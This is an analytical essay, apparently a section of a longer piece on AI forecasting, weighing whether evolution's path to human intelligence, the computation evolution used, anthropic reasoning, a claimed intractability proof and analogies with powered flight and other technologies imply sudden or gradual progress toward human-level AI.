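If a small change produced human intelligence, perhaps intelligence is a single, fairly simple algorithm. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* lists reasons to think so, including that evolution seems to have found it quickly and that the mental moves needed to play Go may be nearly all that a large class of intellectual work requires. The effect on the pace of AI depends on whether developers already have the algorithm. If they don't, finding it could cause a jump in progress. If today's neural networks are already a version of it, developers mainly need more hardware, which usually arrives gradually.

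AI Impacts finds the argument weak because few of the many simple things people have invented caused a jump in anything important. The ape comparison adds less support than it might seem to. Byrnes thinks the cortex runs one general learning algorithm, but chimpanzees have a cortex too. If he is right, most of that algorithm probably evolved long before humans appeared, and the last few million years added something else.

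### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec drew a different lesson from the same history. In 1988 he pointed out that computers could match adults at draughts and on some intelligence tests but could not see or move as well as a one-year-old, which researchers now call Moravec's paradox. He explained that evolution has been refining animals' ability to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old. In his view, we find reasoning hard because our brains are not very good at it, so it is easier for machines to match us.

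The replies Hanson collected from researchers fit this pattern, with far more progress in constraint satisfaction than in grasping objects. Another possible explanation, besides evolution, is that developers can get huge amounts of text about mathematics and check answers automatically, but have nothing comparable for handling objects.

Moravec also thought that reasoning works only because much older skills support it. The step from apes to humans was short for a species that already had those skills, but AI developers may have to supply some of them separately. If he is right, AI should surpass people at reasoning well before it can do nearly everything they do, which makes a sudden jump to human-level AI less likely. AI that reasons well could still speed up progress, because AI research consists largely of reasoning and programming.

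### Whether a bigger brain was enough

AI developers have already made several increases in scale as large as the one from chimpanzee to human brains. Tripling the size of a neural network, along with the amount of data it trains on, takes about nine times as much computation. At the growth rate of 4.2 times a year given by the Foundation for American Innovation, developers add that much in about a year and a half. Some people think brain size was the main cause of the difference between ape and human intelligence, and infer that adding hardware to an AI system near human level would bring a disproportionate improvement. This is doubtful, given how many increases of that size developers have already made.

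AI Impacts also argues that if adding hardware brought outsized gains, developers would already have added it, and would be using enormous amounts by the time their systems approached human level. A jump would then require something, such as a new algorithm, that suddenly made hardware more useful.

This reply is a strong objection to the claim that scale always brings outsized gains, but it leaves open the possibility of a threshold, where one increase mattered much more than another of similar size. A chimpanzee has more than four times as many neurons as a rhesus monkey, which has about 6 billion, yet the technological gap between chimpanzees and monkeys is far smaller than the gap between people and chimpanzees. The comparison also suggests that size alone did not make the difference. Adding brain cells probably brings diminishing returns at some point, as a researcher quoted in Scientific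 American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* argues.

### What evolution was selecting for

In the most influential reply, *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argues that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science, technology or the ability to build on one another's knowledge. A simple change might therefore have made them much better at all three, but there was little selection pressure for it. When those abilities began to matter for survival, they improved rapidly. But AI developers select for usefulness from the start, so he expects AI's usefulness to rise more smoothly.

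*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* compares this to the invention of the aeroplane. Few people were working on powered flight, so the Wright brothers could make several breakthroughs in quick succession. A large, well-funded field would probably have produced more of the intermediate steps first.

Christiano adds that much of the benefit of human intelligence goes to groups, while evolution acts mainly on individuals, who gain little by passing on what they know. AI Impacts makes a similar reply, and also doubts that early humans were a large improvement in short-term survival and reproduction, which are what evolution selects for. If this reply is right, someone selecting for human abilities could have produced a creature with a chimpanzee-sized brain that was like a person but somewhat less capable.

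Christiano puts a limit on how much the ape example can tell us, in a passage that Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discuss. Let s be the probability that one would have given his explanation before looking at the history. If the explanation is true, apes and humans should differ sharply whether or not intelligence has a threshold. So even without a threshold, the chance of seeing such a difference is at least s, and seeing it can multiply the odds in favour of a threshold by at most

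1 / s

Someone who initially gives a threshold a 20 per cent chance has odds of 1 to 4. If s is 50 per cent, the example can at most double those odds to 2 to 4, a probability of 33 per cent. If s is 10 per cent, it can raise them to at most 10 to 4, or 71 per cent. How much the example should change anyone's estimate therefore depends on how natural Christiano's explanation seems.

Yudkowsky thinks the reply amounts to saying that circumstances have changed, so the usual expectation of smooth progress applies again. He grants that general ability should develop somewhat differently when developers are aiming for it. But brains that evolution had selected for chipping hand axes and outwitting other people could also design nuclear power plants. Evolution had added relatively few genes to produce those brains, so he concludes that in some designs "you move a bump and get a lump of capability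 out the other side."

Christiano's reply leaves this conclusion largely intact, because he also allows that simple changes could have transformed a chimpanzee. The two sides disagree about whether AI developers would go long without making such a change. An overlooked idea could still cause a jump, but a simple improvement is less likely to be missed in AI than it was in evolution, because many people are looking for ways to make AI more useful.

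Richard Ngo, who named Christiano's reply the "changing selection pressures argument", is less confident than Christiano that developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful change. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), he gives this only a 30 per cent chance, citing the AI field's dismissal of neural networks after *Perceptrons*, a book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, set out the limits of early versions. Developers may also have to train AI on tasks that are easy to measure and hope that other abilities follow, which would make their position more like evolution's. If an idea makes better use of computation, finding it late could cause a bigger jump, because developers will have more computation to use it with.

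### Culture as the cause of human success

Christiano's reply still treats individual intelligence as important. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives more of the credit to culture, the knowledge and skills that people learn from one another and add to over generations. In one of his examples, intelligence could not make up for a lack of this knowledge. The Burke and Wills expedition ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861, and the explorers ate nardoo, a plant that local people knew how to prepare safely. They didn't follow the full method, and Burke and Wills died despite having plenty of it to eat.

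Experiments on young children suggest the same. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave similar tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and two-year-old children. The children were no better than the chimpanzees at problems about space, quantity and cause, but far better at learning from others. However, two-year-olds are a poor guide to adult reasoning, and no chimpanzee grows up to learn algebra, even with human teachers. Culture and general reasoning also developed in the same species over much the same period, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

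Culture can explain why the change was abrupt. If each learner in a chain copies a skill correctly 90 per cent of the time, the first mistake comes on the tenth attempt on average. At 95 per cent it comes on the twentieth, and at 99 per cent on the hundredth. Ngo cites research by Lewis and Laland showing that this accuracy strongly affects the growth of culture. A small improvement in memory or imitation could therefore greatly increase how much a group knows, even if each person is only slightly cleverer.

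Quintin Pope's *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* estimates how much culture sped up human progress. He assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a twenty-year generation. Without culture, all of that learning is lost at death, and only genetic changes carry over. If culture preserves even one part in 10,000 of the learning, it advances about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. The estimate is very rough, since it treats one update in a brain as equal to one generation of natural selection, but the difference is so large that the details hardly matter.

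Pope argues that AI developers can't get a jump like the human one by keeping learning that used to be lost. They already put most of their computation into training one large model, instead of training millions of small ones and discarding what each has learned. So if culture caused the human jump, the step from apes to humans gives little reason to expect a similar jump in AI.

Yudkowsky considered a version of this objection in 2013. If people owe most of their success to crossing a threshold for sharing knowledge, that happens only once, and better brains might bring much smaller gains. He replied that humans may be only 1 per cent of the way past the threshold. AI systems could copy themselves exactly and share skills directly, while a person needs years to teach a student. But he also acknowledged that going from no sharing to a little might matter more than going from a little to perfect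 sharing. The ape example can't settle which change matters more, because it includes only the first.

AI also doesn't have to build up a culture from nothing, since developers can train it on human writing. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* mentions that this could cause a jump if a system suddenly became able to understand everything people had written. But language models got better at using text over several generations, so the trend in AI progress already includes much of the benefit. Writing also leaves out much practical skill and everything that nobody has discovered yet.

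AI systems could add new knowledge by doing research or gathering their own data, and Pope thinks either could make progress very fast. He expects the change to be less abrupt than the one culture brought, because neither would suddenly unlock a learning process many orders of magnitude faster than the previous one. Patel's idea of merging what many copies of a model have learned would be the closest parallel to human culture. Where developers now discard most of what a model learns while working, keeping it could speed up progress, regardless of what explains the step from apes to humans.

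## Whether evolution's success shows that the search is affordable

The step from apes to humans came at the end of an evolutionary search that began with the first nervous systems. Premise 4 of the five-step argument relies on that whole search, and the hope is that engineers can find with far fewer resources what evolution found blindly. That depends on how many resources the search took, how much its success on Earth depended on luck, and whether any method could find an algorithm like the one evolution found in a reasonable time.

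### Adding up the computation

Cotra's highest anchor, 1e41 FLOP, is an estimate of all the computation that animals' neurons have ever done. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* explains how she got it:

1. Animals have had neurons for about 600 million years, or roughly 1e16 seconds.
2. The typical animal in that time was something like a nematode, a tiny worm, and about 1e21 of them were alive at any moment.
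3. Each worm's neurons did the equivalent of 10,000 FLOP/s.
4. All the worms together therefore did 1e25 FLOP/s, and over 1e16 seconds this comes to 1e41 FLOP.

Large brains add little to the total. At 1e15 FLOP/s per person, today's human population performs slightly less computation per second than Cotra's worms, and humans didn't exist for almost all of those 600 million years.

The total depends heavily on how much a neuron computes. A worm like *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so 10,000 FLOP/s is about 33 FLOP/s per neuron. Shulman and Bostrom counted mainly insects and assumed more computation per neuron. They assumed 1e19 insects with 100,000 neurons each, as in a fruit fly, and multiplied by ten to cover all other animals, which makes 1e25 neurons. A very simple model of a neuron uses about 1,000 FLOP/s, and one that reproduces its electrical behaviour uses 1.2 million. Finer detail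 can multiply that by up to 10,000, while models that treat groups of neurons as units can use up to 1,000 times less computation than the simple one.

They concluded that a computer would need between 1e31 and 1e44 FLOP/s to simulate a billion years of evolution in one year, although their own inputs put the lower end nearer 1e34. A year has about 3e7 seconds, so the corrected range is 3e41 to 3e51 FLOP in total. Cotra's figure is slightly below that range.

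The 1e45 FLOP that Erdil uses as a ceiling instead measures how much computation the available energy could have powered. As Ahuja and Schmidt explain in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, the method converts the energy that Earth receives from the Sun into operations at Landauer's limit, the physical minimum energy per operation. Since no animal is that efficient, they tried two more realistic conversion rates. The efficiency of a human brain gives 6e40 FLOP, and that of a whole human body gives 2e40. Both are within a factor of five of Cotra's figure, and Ahuja and Schmidt put both at four to six orders of magnitude below the Landauer estimate.

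Sunlight alone would allow a far higher ceiling than 1e45. Earth intercepts about 1.7e17 watts, which over 600 million years is enough energy to erase about 1e54 bits at 3e-21 joules each. A ceiling of 1e45 must therefore be based on a small part of that energy or on many erasures per operation. With a ceiling of 1e54, the yearly chance of success in Erdil's calculation would start at 2.5 per cent instead of 4.

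Even 1e41 FLOP would have cost 1e24 dollars at 2020 prices, about ten billion times the world's annual economic output. If the price of computation halves every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed, that cost will take a century to fall to a trillion dollars. So the search is affordable only if engineers can do it with far less computation than evolution used.

Shulman and Bostrom give good reasons to expect that engineers could search for intelligence more efficiently than evolution did. Much of natural selection had nothing to do with intelligence, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. In dangerous surroundings, animals often died before the ability to learn could benefit them. Engineers can select for intelligence alone and use tests that gradually get harder.

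Nobody knows how much computation this would save. Shulman and Bostrom say it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Saving 5 orders on Cotra's figure would still leave engineers needing 1e36 FLOP, two billion times the computation used to train Grok 4, while saving 15 would leave them needing 1e26, which developers have already exceeded. The estimate of evolution's computation is therefore very little help in predicting how much the search will need.

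### What the count leaves out

Rerunning evolution would require simulating a world as well as brains, because neurons respond to their surroundings. Cotra's figure covers only the brains, and the forecaster Nuño Sempere had objected to this omission. Ahuja and Schmidt originally set out to estimate how much computation simulating the world would take, but they found it hard to make progress.

Suppose the simulation devotes 1e25 FLOP/s to the world, as much as to the neurons. Earth's surface is about 5e14 square metres, so each square metre gets about 2e10 FLOP/s, which is plenty for video-game physics. But dividing the same computation among 1e21 worms gives each worm only 10,000 FLOP/s for everything it touches, smells and eats. Whether the world takes a small share of the computation or most of it depends on how much detail evolution needed, which nobody knows.

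*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* takes the objection to its limit. It argues that selection acts on whole organisms in their environment, not just on neurons, so the count should include every relevant atom. It assumes 1e28 atoms for each of 1e10 people, multiplies by a million to cover other life and the surroundings, and counts one calculation per atom per second. It states a total of 1e70, but its numbers multiply to 1e60.

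| Estimate | What it counts | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and Schmidt | Energy, at the efficiency of a human body or brain | 2e40 to 6e40 |
| Cotra | Neurons in all animals | 1e41 |
| Shulman and Bostrom | Simulating 1e25 neurons for a billion years | 3e41 to 3e51 |
| Erdil | Energy, at the physical limit | at most 1e45 |
| *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* | Atoms in organisms and their surroundings | 1e60 |

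An engineer has no reason to simulate atoms, and according to the essay, there is little reason to think that developers will reach its bound. Shulman and Bostrom find it more plausible that an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would work better than a copy of nature. AlphaZero needed only a board and a set of rules, and a language model that trains on text needs no simulated world. The missing environment is a serious problem for anyone who treats 1e41 as a firm upper limit, but a much smaller one for developers, because they are not rerunning evolution.

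However much computation is available, a search also needs a set of designs that contains a good one. For example, someone who tested only networks of 302 neurons would never find a human mind. But a set large enough to be safe contains too many designs to try. Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate that between 1e30 and 1e40 creatures have ever lived. If each of 1e40 creatures had tried a different sequence of DNA, they could have covered every possible sequence 66 letters long, whereas the human genome has 3 billion letters.

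Evolution therefore cannot have succeeded by trying everything. It must have followed a path of small changes, each useful enough to survive, from a starting point that made such a path possible. Part of that starting point was older than neurons. Cells could already read a genome and grow a body from it, and a small change in DNA often produced a slightly different animal rather than a dead one. Cotra's count begins with the first neurons, so it leaves out the work of evolving that machinery. AI developers have to supply a substitute for the machinery when they choose which kinds of network and training method to consider.

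### How lucky Earth was

The estimates so far assume that one planet's worth of evolution is enough. If intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, a fair estimate of how much search is needed has to include the failures on all the others. It is hard to tell how often evolution fails because of a selection effect: people would find themselves on a planet where it succeeded, however rare such planets are.

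Suppose the universe has a million planets with life, and two possibilities seem equally likely. In the easy world, intelligence evolves on one planet in ten, producing 100,000 civilisations. In the hard world, it evolves on one in a million, producing one. We then notice that intelligence evolved on Earth.

One approach is the self-sampling assumption (SSA), under which people reason as if they were randomly selected from all the observers of their kind who actually exist. In both the easy world and the hard world, every observer lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. That observation was certain either way, so the two possibilities remain equally likely.

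Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), one's own existence is also evidence that there are many observers, so we multiply the probability of each world by the number of observers in it who are in our position. If every civilisation has the same population, the odds become 100,000 to 1 in favour of the easy world.

| | Easy world | Hard world |
|---|---|---|
| Civilisations | 100,000 | 1 |
| Civilisations that find intelligence evolved on their planet | 100% | 100% |
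| Probability under SSA | 50% | 50% |
| Probability under SIA | 99.999% | 0.001% |

A visitor who landed at random on one of the million planets and found a civilisation would also be right to give odds of 100,000 to 1. Supporters of SSA say we are not in the visitor's position, because we could never have found ourselves on an empty planet.

Philosophers have not settled which assumption is right. SIA supports the evolutionary argument, but it has consequences that are hard to accept. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, if intelligence is hard to evolve, it evolves on only one planet in 1e1000. Even if the biological evidence favoured that view by a trillion trillion to one, a follower of SIA should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the view is wrong. SIA also implies that anyone who gives even the slightest probability to an infinite number of observers like us should be certain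 that they exist. It seems unwise to base a technology forecast on such a principle.

SIA doesn't favour the easiest possible evolution either. Intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear on Earth, and we see no sign of aliens. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, few civilisations would find themselves on a planet as old as ours without seeing any others.

### Birds and octopuses

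Forecasters who prefer the self-sampling assumption (SSA) can still learn from parts of Earth's history that human existence did not require. Humans could not exist unless their own ancestors had evolved good brains, for example, but they did not need crows and octopuses to evolve them too.

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses independently evolved large nervous systems, and they remember, signal to one another visually and use tools. The line leading to crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom mention a crow named Betty who, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to pull a bucket of food out of a tube. Crows lack the six-layered cortex of mammals, so more than one arrangement of neurons can support such behaviour.

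Convergent evolution is the separate appearance of the same trait in different lineages. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), it counts as ordinary evidence about how easily that trait evolves. Suppose animals as clever as crows appear alongside every civilisation if such brains are easy to evolve, and alongside one civilisation in a hundred if they are hard. Someone who starts with even odds and then sees crows should put the odds at 100 to 1 that such brains are easy to evolve.

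This supports only the claim that *crow-level* intelligence is easy once there are nervous systems, and there are several ways in which human-level intelligence could still have needed a great deal of luck:

- All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and nervous systems like ours may have evolved only once. Eyes show how much a shared inheritance can matter. They evolved separately in many lines, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had.
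- A crow's brain may work in a way that cannot be extended to human abilities, just as the methods of a chess program cannot easily be extended to other tasks.
- No other line has reached the human level. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the first species to develop technology tends to take over the planet, and people have driven many others to extinction.

Neurons may be less of a worry for AI developers, who already have artificial networks that learn. The remaining possibility, that crow brains cannot be extended, is harder to dismiss. Still, the examples cover most of the distance from a worm to an ape, making it unlikely that every part of that distance needed extraordinary luck.

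### Hard steps and the time they take

Another clue is that intelligence appeared late in the period when Earth can support life, as the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out in 1983. By recent estimates, the oceans will evaporate in a little over a billion years, which makes the whole period about 5.5 billion years long. Evolution took about 4.4 billion of those years to produce intelligence.

There is no obvious reason why the time intelligence typically takes to evolve should match the time a planet stays habitable. If it were typically much shorter, most civilisations would appear early in their planet's habitable period. If it were typically much longer, most planets would never produce one, and the few that did would have been lucky. Carter thought our late arrival favoured the second possibility, which counts against the evolutionary argument because it means that intelligence usually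 doesn't evolve on a planet like Earth.

But the same reasoning limits how many lucky steps there were. A step is hard if it would normally take longer than the planet lasts. Hanson gave the example of someone who has an hour to open five locks by trial and error, when the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. We hear only about people who succeed. For them, the three hardest locks each took about a quarter of an hour on average, because anyone who spent much longer on one ran out of time. The time left over at the end is about as long.

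If Earth's history had *n* hard steps, the chance that a successful planet finishes within a fraction *x* of its habitable time is

*x* to the power of *n*

Intelligence evolved on Earth after 4.4 of the 5.5 billion years available, so *x* is 0.8. If evolving intelligence takes three hard steps, 51 per cent of the planets that succeed would do so at least this early. The share falls to 21 per cent with seven steps and about 1 per cent with twenty. In this model, Earth's timing therefore rules out hundreds of hard steps, but not a handful.

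Very lucky steps matter for AI only if they happened in the evolution of brains. Developers can ignore any that came earlier, such as the origin of life or of complex cells. If there were seven steps and the last has just happened, the other six would be scattered at random over 4.4 billion years. Neurons have existed for about 14 per cent of that time, so on average 0.8 of the six would have happened since neurons appeared. The chance that any of the six happened in the 6 million years since our ancestors separated from chimpanzees' is under 1 per cent. The model thus allows one or two very lucky steps in the history of brains.

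In a 2025 reassessment of the model, the geobiologist Daniel Mills and colleagues argued that there may have been no hard steps. On their account, evolution had to wait for suitable conditions on Earth, and each new form of life could then have appeared fairly soon after conditions allowed. Complex animals need oxygen, for example, and for most of Earth's history there was too little of it. An innovation that seems to have happened only once may have happened several times, with the other lines dying out or the first to succeed leaving no room for rivals.

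If they are right, intelligence arrived late because air and oceans changed slowly, and Carter's inference fails. That would help the evolutionary argument, since computers don't have to wait for those changes. But it would not show that finding a good brain design takes little compute, because the nervous systems of worms, insects and fish still performed 1e41 FLOP or more along the way. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SSA gives the argument moderate support at most, which seems about right.

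### A claimed proof that learning is intractable

Another objection is that cleverness will not help, because no feasible method can produce a human-like mind from data. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists, claim to have proved this in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). Their argument uses the standard computer science concept of tractability. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. If the time grows with the cube of the size, a problem of size 100 takes a million steps, but if it doubles with each unit of size, the same problem takes more than 10³⁰ steps.

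They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect examples of what people do in different situations and may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. She must find a program, no longer than a fixed limit, that behaves in a human way slightly more often than chance. If 4 of 16 possible responses are ones a person might give, chance is 25 per cent, and she has to beat that by only a little. She may even fail most of the time. The proof that she has no tractable method goes like this:

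1. Consider a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. It supplies strings of bits, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin.
2. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that working out which is true is intractable.
3. Suppose Ingenia did have a tractable learning method. Give it the puzzle, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviour.
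4. Test the resulting program on new examples, and repeat the process enough times to rule out bad luck. If a program beats chance, the perfect program must exist. If none does, it almost certainly doesn't.
5. This would solve the puzzle in a reasonable time, which contradicts Hirahara's result. So Ingenia has no such method.

(Like most results of this type, it depends on the widely held but unproven belief that the hardest problems in a class called NP have no fast solution.)

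They conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, and that systems which seem human are "decoys" that careful testing will expose. They argue that building a mind in pieces would not help, because a tractable way to make the pieces and put them together would be a tractable way to make the whole.

The proof by van Rooij and colleagues is about the intractability of finding a suitable program. The obvious objection is that humans exist, but the proof already assumes that thinking is a form of computation, and therefore that such a program exists. It also allows for the program to run quickly. Similarly, a computer can easily multiply two large prime numbers, but nobody knows a fast way to recover them from the product.

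That explains how human minds can work, but not how they came about. Evolution was also a search, and it produced them. One could reply that it used an astronomical amount of computation, or that it didn't learn from examples of human behaviour. One could also object that a theorem of this kind is about every problem of a certain type, while evolution had to solve only one, but AI developers also have to solve only one.

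This is close to the central objection in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), a reply by the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy. He notes that Ingenia's examples start out as a record of human behaviour, but the proof requires her method to cope with any pattern of examples that a computer can generate quickly. Human behaviour is far more orderly than these patterns need to be. A record of people playing chess, for instance, consists almost entirely of legal moves. A method could therefore work on human behaviour and fail on Hirahara's puzzle, in which case the proof reaches no contradiction.

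Guerzhoy shows that the proof would also rule out tasks that machines can already learn. The proof doesn't depend on the examples being human behaviour. If they were instead the labelled photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection for testing image recognition, the same proof would imply that no machine can learn to classify them. Neural networks have done this since 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

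The remaining claim is that every feasible learning method has some pattern it cannot learn, which computer scientists have accepted since the 1980s. Guerzhoy suggests that applying this to human behaviour is like calling one particular logic puzzle hard because puzzles of its kind are hard in general.

One way to repair the proof would be to find a part of human behaviour that really is unlearnable. If a person encrypts messages with a secret random key, no machine could predict the resulting text without the key, but nobody needs an AI system to predict it. Another candidate is the complicated procedures people carry out with pen and paper, but these may be much easier to learn if the data includes the intermediate steps.

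Guerzhoy's objection is decisive against this proof, and he sees fundamental barriers to any proof of this kind. He doesn't claim to have shown that human-level AI is possible. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), a paper hosted by the computer science department at his university, uses the dispute as an example of how stating an argument precisely can expose its flaws. In a preprint, van Rooij and Guest continue to describe AI systems as decoys that "cannot scale".

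A successful search has to find a suitable inductive bias, which is a learner's built-in tendency to prefer some patterns over others. Every learner has such a bias. AlexNet's design, for example, suits photographs because it checks every part of a picture for the same small shapes. No bias suits every possible pattern, but a good one can make a particular kind of pattern easy to learn. Children learn to behave like people from a few years of examples, so a suitable bias for human behaviour exists, and much of it came from evolution. Guerzhoy accepts that researchers may never find one for machines.

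The way evolution produced human intelligence is a reason to expect gradual AI progress. Evolution's search was feasible only because many small improvements were useful along the way. If machines can follow a similar path, developers should also get there through a long series of partial successes, each of which would look like ordinary progress. A sudden jump is more likely if small improvements to what developers have tried don't lead to the good designs, but in that case evolution's success is little evidence of how much searching it will take to find them.

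## Other technologies that had an example in nature

Engineers have often tried to build something that already existed in nature, and their record is a partial test of whether a natural example helps predict when a technology will arrive. People usually cite powered flight, which succeeded. Fusion power also had a natural example, the Sun, but has taken far longer.

### What birds showed

Birds showed that something heavier than air could fly, but not that a machine could carry a person, because flight gets harder with size. Doubling every length in a bird raises its weight eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so each square metre of wing has to hold up twice as much. Lift grows with the square of speed, so the larger bird must fly about 1.4 times as fast, which takes about 1.4 times as much power per kilogram. The heaviest flying birds weigh around 20 kilograms. In 1901 the astronomer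 Simon Newcomb used this kind of reasoning to argue that passenger aircraft were a distant prospect. The brain is a better existence proof in this respect, since it already works at the level AI developers are aiming for.

The powered aeroplane took about a century to develop. In 1799 the English engineer George Cayley sketched a craft with fixed wings for lift and a separate device for thrust, instead of the flapping wings that give a bird both. Otto Lilienthal studied storks, made around 2,000 glides in Germany from 1891, and died after a crash in 1896. Wilbur and Orville Wright flew a powered aeroplane in December 1903. By then people had been flying for 120 years in balloons, whose design was not based on birds.

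### Engines and the date of the first flight

In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo imagines a debate in the late 1800s. "Shorty" expects flying machines within a few years after engines match the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle. "Longs" replies that nobody understands how birds soar or steer, and that evolution needed billions of generations to produce them. The two then argue about AI. Shorty expects human-level AI within a few years after developers become able to train a brain-sized network for the length of a human lifetime. Longs objects that brains learn from far less data than artificial networks do, and that nobody knows why.

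Kokotajlo guessed that power-to-weight ratio was the key quantity for flight before he had looked at any figures. He then found that the Wrights' engine had a ratio close to that of bird muscle, and a research assistant collected data on other engines. The ratio had improved over time, and flight arrived at about the point where engines caught up with birds. Kokotajlo concludes that insight and experiment determined who flew first, but not the decade in which it happened. His data are rough because the assistant couldn't find figures for many engines, most of the steam engine weights are for whole locomotives, and the bird figure comes from one species.

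The physics explains why engines mattered so much. The power needed for level flight is

P = W × v / r

where W is the aircraft's weight in newtons, v its speed in metres per second, and r the ratio of lift to drag. The Wrights' aeroplane weighed about 3,300 newtons with its pilot, flew at about 13 metres a second and had a ratio of about 8, so it needed roughly 5.4 kilowatts of thrust power. Their propellers turned about three quarters of the engine's output into thrust, which raises the requirement to 7.2 kilowatts. The engine gave about 9. With propellers that wasted half the power, they would have needed almost 11 kilowatts and could not have stayed up.

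Knowledge of wings and propellers reduced the engine power needed for flight. *Brains planes blimps and algorithms*, a forum essay that likens planes to birds and AI to brains, describes how the Wrights spent a long time studying birds, helped develop simple models of lift and tested them in wind tunnels. They also used gliders to work out how to control an aircraft before they had an engine.

The Wright brothers' rival Samuel Langley, who ran the Smithsonian Institution, had an engine with about four times as much power for its weight as theirs. His aircraft fell into the Potomac River twice, the second time nine days before the Wrights succeeded. Hiram Maxim's huge steam-powered machine had briefly lifted off its rails in 1894, but nobody could have steered it. A forecaster who saw that and expected practical aeroplanes within three or four years would have been several years too early.

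Kokotajlo's claim about the decade mostly holds despite this. Inventors who could control an aircraft but lacked a good engine built gliders, while those who had engines but little control crashed. The Wrights combined the two soon after both were available. But the case gives less support to the idea that one resource determines the date, since the power-to-weight ratio looks like the key quantity partly because we know that the Wrights had solved the problem of control by 1903.

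He also argues that a large surplus of the key resource makes insight less necessary. He says that an engine 100 times more powerful would not have made Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine fly, but would have made it much easier to find *some* design that did. His example was a U-shaped craft with a rotor on each tip and a low centre of gravity. He later admitted that the example was mistaken, because a low centre of gravity does not keep a hovering craft upright. The general point is still sound, but even with unlimited power someone would have had to work out how to control the aircraft.

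### Whether flight sped up

The distance record for heavier-than-air craft began to grow much faster only after the Wrights' first powered flights in 1903. Lilienthal's longest glides had covered about 250 metres, and the Wrights' best flight on their first day covered 260 metres. By October 1905 they had flown 39 kilometres, 150 times as far. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew about 3,000 kilometres across the Atlantic. That was another 78-fold increase in fourteen years, which is fast but much slower than the growth from 1903 to 1905.

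The five-step argument predicts this pattern of slow progress until a resource reaches the needed level and very fast progress afterwards. But flight had a physical threshold, because an aeroplane with four fifths of the power it needs can't stay in the air. Language models have no such threshold, and one with four fifths of the computation is only slightly worse. AI developers have been selling useful systems for years without reaching human level, so AI's trend already includes some of the kind of gains that aviation made quickly after 1903.

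### Why a complicated brain may be no obstacle

Kokotajlo argues mainly against a common reason for expecting human-level AI to be far away, which is that the brain has some important property that evolution took a long time to produce and nobody knows how to give to a machine. He thinks this is almost no evidence, because brains would have such properties even if a simple network ten times larger could do the same work.

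A brain ten times larger would be a heavy burden on an animal, so selection would favour clever refinements instead. A longer childhood would give the animal more to learn from but also more chances to be eaten, which favours built-in instincts. Natural selection was already acting on millions of animals, so testing refinements took few extra resources. Some instincts may also make an animal want to reproduce without contributing to its intelligence.

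An argument from a missing property therefore has to show both that human-level AI needs the property and that developers won't find it soon after they have enough computation. Kokotajlo considers data efficiency as an example. A bird that used energy as inefficiently as a plane does would soon die, but planes still work, so machines might also manage with inefficient learning. He then makes a stronger case that AI needs data efficiency and won't get it soon. An AI system running a company or designing chips can't make thousands of expensive mistakes while it learns, researchers have failed for decades to match human efficiency, and larger networks may not close the gap. He calls this a good argument but isn't persuaded, because he suspects that someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly about energy efficiency or flight control, and would have been wrong about both.

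His reasoning makes human-level AI look easier, but it also undermines premise 4. If machines don't need the brain's refinements, they may not need a better learning algorithm either, and more scale might be enough.

Kokotajlo says flight is only weak evidence about AI and asks for a study of other machines with a natural counterpart. He thinks that if flight turned out to be typical of them, this would be strong evidence for early human-level AI.

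### Fusion, solar cells, dialysis and living cells

Four more cases suggest that it was not. The dates for "understood" are approximate, since understanding came in stages.

| Natural example | When people understood it | When engineering first worked | Whether it surpassed nature, and on what measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird flight | Theory of lift, about 1900 to 1920 | 1903 | Yes in load at once, and later in speed; no in energy efficiency |
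| The Sun's fusion | Late 1930s | Bomb in 1952; more energy out than the laser put in, 2022 | Yes in temperature and power per cubic metre; no commercial power plant |
| Photosynthesis | Need for light, 1779; carbon chemistry, about 1950 | Practical silicon solar cell, 1954 | Yes in share of sunlight captured; no in building and repairing itself |
| Kidney | Filtration proposed in the 1840s, confirmed in the 1920s | First patient saved, 1945 | No, in size, continuous operation or range of functions |
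| Self-replicating cell | DNA's structure, 1953; genetic code, 1960s | Synthetic genome in an existing cell, 2010 | No; nobody has shown a cell built wholly from non-living parts that reproduces |

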